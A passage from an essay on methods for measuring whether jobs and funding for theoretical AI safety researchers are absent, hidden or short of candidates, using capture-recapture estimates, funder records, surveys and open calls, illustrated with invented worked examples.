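*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applies the method to patients, gives four conditions for it to work. The population must be closed, which here means both lists must cover the same year. The researchers must be able to match entries reliably. If they missed one post that appeared on both lists, m would fall to 11 and the estimate would rise to 65. The lists must also be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each.

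Private hiring violates the last condition, because privately filled posts can't appear on a public board. But the formula still works if the survey is equally likely to find advertised and unadvertised posts. In the example, if the survey also found 40 per cent of the unadvertised posts, the 12 it found imply 30 unadvertised posts in all.

Even this weaker condition fails if some posts are well known, because those posts are likely to be on both lists. The next table divides the same invented posts into well-known and obscure ones. Boards list 75 per cent of the well-known posts and 25 per cent of the obscure ones, while the survey finds 60 and 20 per cent respectively.

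| Invented posts | On public boards | Found by the survey | On both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Obscure | 15 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| All | 30 | 24 | 12 | 80 |

The formula still gives 60, but there are really 80 posts, so 38 are on neither list, rather than the 18 the formula implies. If the team could tell which posts were well known, it could get the right answer here by applying the formula to each group and adding the results. But a team might not know what makes some posts harder to find.

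The estimate can also be too high. Beręsewicz and colleagues tried to count Polish employers with at least one vacancy by comparing the employment offices' database with a commercial job board. The board charged employers and attracted more skilled jobs, so few employers used both. The simple formula gave totals 2.3 to 2.8 times the official survey's. A study of theorists could overestimate in the same way if the team knew the privately hired ones better than the rest, and so found more of them.

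Another danger is that researchers may use one list to build the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to keeping some fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. In the invented example, suppose the survey team runs short of names and contacts six more people through the advertisements. The survey then covers 30 posts, 18 of them also on the boards, and the estimate drops from 60 to 50 although the market hasn't changed. To prevent this, the team should find people to survey through staff pages, papers and grant announcements, not through the register.

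A third list would help, perhaps of the employers that theorists name in their papers. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that researchers with only two lists can't test whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. But Jones and colleagues found that three may not be enough. They combined records of treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine. The lists named about 193,000 people, and the police and probation services referred some of them to treatment. Four statistical models fitted these records perfectly but gave estimates from 288,000 to 927,000.

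For a fuller treatment, Beręsewicz and colleagues refer readers to *Capture-recapture methods for the social and medical sciences* (2017), a standard text edited by Böhning, Bunge and van der Heijden.

Even when every condition holds, small numbers make the estimate imprecise. The Dutch study uses an adjusted formula,

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which gives about 59 in the first example. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 49 to 84, so anywhere from 7 to 42 posts could be on neither list. The narrow count would be far worse. If boards carried five narrow posts and the survey found four, an overlap of two would give an estimate of 10 by the simple formula, an overlap of one would give 20, and no overlap would give no estimate at all. For narrow posts it would be better to telephone every employer and funder than to rely on a formula.

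### Funders' records of applications and awards

Funders know which applicants they rejected. For each application, a study needs the type of research, the applicant's experience, the amount requested, the stage it reached and the decision. Anyone could code the Alignment Project's 60 awards from UK AISI's public list, but only AISI can code the rejections. Its staff could apply the same rules as the register's two raters and publish only the totals, which would protect applicants' privacy unless a category contained just a few people.

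Funders should also record the grants they initiate. A record of open calls alone would miss the largest award in theoretical AI safety, a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Resolution that was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution plans to use part of the money for grants to outside researchers, so it will soon have grant records of its own.

Success rates for applications can understate the share of people who get funded if the same people apply to several funders. Suppose ten theorists each apply to four funders, and eight of the theorists get one grant each. Only 20 per cent of the applications succeed, but 80 per cent of the people get money. Theorists may also adapt their proposals to what a funder wants. Someone who would rather study agency may add an experiment on a language model, which would make their interests look broader in the records than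 they are. The application form could ask what the person would do with unrestricted money.

Comparing success rates takes a surprisingly large number of applications. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number needed in each of two groups with success rates p1 and p2:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

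Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which means accepting a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 10 and 20 per cent, n is about 199, so the team would need about 200 theoretical applications and about 200 others.

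With 30 in each group, the chance of detecting the difference would be about one in five. The team would probably find nothing significant and might wrongly conclude that funders treated theorists like everyone else. Larger differences require much smaller samples, and about 36 in each group would be enough to tell 5 per cent from 30. But a team sampling a small field can expect to detect only very large differences.

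Counting every application would eliminate sampling error. If 30 theorists applied in one year and 3 succeeded, the success rate for that year was 10 per cent. But a complete count of one round can't show whether reviewers generally favour experiments or theorists were unlucky that time. To find out, researchers would have to combine records from several funders or years. At 50 theoretical applications a year, reaching 200 would take four years.

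### Allowing for differences between applicants

A lower success rate for theorists does not show that funders undervalue theory, because the theorists may be less experienced. In the following invented example, 10 per cent of theorists and 20 per cent of experimenters succeed.

| Invented applications | Theorists funded | Experimenters funded |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants | 12 of 40 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
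| Newcomers | 8 of 160 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

At each level of experience, funders treat the two kinds of research alike. The overall gap exists only because a larger share of the theorists are newcomers. The team could divide applicants by experience in this way, match each theorist to a similar experimenter, or use regression to adjust for several differences at once. Having so few theorists is a serious drawback for matching, which Hickey and colleagues warn requires a larger initial sample because some people will have no match.

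The team could also easily adjust for too much. If experienced theorists have left because nobody would pay them, the lack of experience among those who remain is partly a result of the thin market, so the team should report the unadjusted gap as well. Reviewers' scores are an even worse basis for adjustment. A reviewer who thinks theory rarely succeeds will give it a low score for feasibility, so comparing only proposals with equal scores would hide the preference the team wants to measure. Publication counts are also hard to compare, since a proof may take a year and an experiment a month.

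It would be better to ask several experts, including theorists, to judge each applicant's earlier written work without seeing the proposal or the decision. They might still disagree about what counts as good theory, but the team could measure by how much.

Equal success rates do not prove equal treatment either. After Open Philanthropy announced a high bar for research on agency, weaker candidates had a reason not to apply. If only the strongest theorists applied, they could have succeeded as often as experimenters while meeting a much stricter standard. We therefore need records of how strong the funded and rejected applicants were in each group, as well as the share funded.

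### A survey of people who left or never applied

Funders' records omit anyone who gave up before applying. To find trained people who left the field, the team could start with former fellows of MATS, PIBBSS and Dovetail, former MIRI staff, and researchers whom Arb Research named in one annual catalogue but not in the next. MATS could also contact the 651 applicants who ticked theory for summer 2026 and received no offer.

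No list exists of people who never applied anywhere. The team could ask mathematics departments and the organisers of alignment conferences to pass on the survey, and ask each respondent to name others. The team would find examples of discouraged theorists this way but could not estimate how many there are, because people who care about the subject are more likely to answer.

Questions about past actions would be more reliable than questions about motives. Someone who left after two rejections may sincerely say that the research had stopped looking promising, and someone who lost interest may blame the funding. The team could ask when people last applied, whether they succeeded, how long they worked without pay and what they do now. The order of events would help to separate the two cases. A theorist who kept working unpaid for a year after a grant ended probably left for lack of money, while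 one who turned down an extension did not.

The survey should include people who left experimental safety research. If they left at the same rate as theorists and for the same reasons, the problem would not be specific to theory.

Many people will say they would return for a two-year salary, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything. The team could test their answers by sending them the next real vacancy and counting how many apply.

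### Open calls as natural experiments

Each funding call for theorists is a natural experiment, because it changes the market in a way outsiders can observe. The number of *qualified* applicants matters most. A usable definition of "qualified" comes from MATS, whose theory track looks for people who can direct their own research, reason formally and write clearly about abstract ideas, and gives more weight to proven ability in hard formal work than to academic background. Two raters could judge applicants' written work by these criteria.

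The team would also have to set thresholds in advance. It might count five or more qualified applicants per place as a flood and fewer than two as a trickle.

A flood of applicants would count strongly against the view that candidates are scarce. It would support the view that there are too few places only if many of the applicants had no suitable place already. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms, so some applicants may just want a better job. When Resolution hires from another employer, as it did from AISI and Timaeus, the team can watch whether that employer fills the post. Finding an equally good replacement soon would show that capable theorists were waiting for a place, while a year of searching without success would show that candidates are scarce.

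A small number of applications is harder to interpret. Capable theorists may not exist, may already have positions or may have given up. The call may also be unattractive because it has a short deadline or requires experiments. The team could ask known theorists why they didn't apply. It could also compare a theory call with an experimental call of the same size and length. If both drew few applications, that would suggest the problem isn't specific to theory.

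Repeated funding calls would show whether discouraged theorists come back. The Alignment Project would have been a good test, but UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Resolution will probably keep hiring for several years, so it could publish how many qualified theorists apply each year. Its founders already think a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. But Resolution isn't recruiting newcomers, so we couldn't infer anything about them from a low number of applicants there.

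The conditional $52 million of Resolution's grant is a poor substitute for such figures. It depends on computing needs as well as hiring, so it could arrive even if recruitment goes badly or be delayed even if recruitment goes well.

### Reading the results together

No single result is enough to reach a verdict. For example, a low number of applicants is consistent with both a hidden market and a shortage of candidates, but the team can use the survey of recent hires to distinguish between them. The team should also assess newcomers and experienced researchers separately, because an employer may struggle to find a research director while turning away dozens of capable beginners.

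In the table below, an asterisk marks a cell that public data can already fill, at least roughly, and a dagger marks one that public data can fill only in part. For example, public calls show which posts employers announced but not which they kept private, and MATS's admissions figures cover training places but not jobs. The unmarked cells need new surveys or funders' private records.

| Evidence | Absent | Hidden | Short of candidates | Thin only on the narrow count |
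|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and estimate of unlisted posts | Few posts of any kind, listed or unlisted † | Few listed posts, many unlisted † | Many listed posts, several still empty after six months † | Few narrow posts, many wide ones * |
| Funders' records | Strong theorists apply and mostly get nothing | Many awards without a public call | Few strong theorists apply, and money for theory goes unspent | Few narrow awards, many wide ones * |
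| Recent hires and grantees | Few people, most with a single offer | Many people, most chosen without a public call | Most had several offers | Wide theorists had several offers, narrow ones rarely did |
| People who left or never applied | Many capable people, who apply when told of a real post | Capable people left because they heard of no openings, although places existed | Few capable people | Many capable people moved from narrow to wide research |
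| Open calls | A flood of qualified people without places † | A trickle, because most qualified people have places | A trickle, even after several calls | A flood for narrow places, but not for wide ones |
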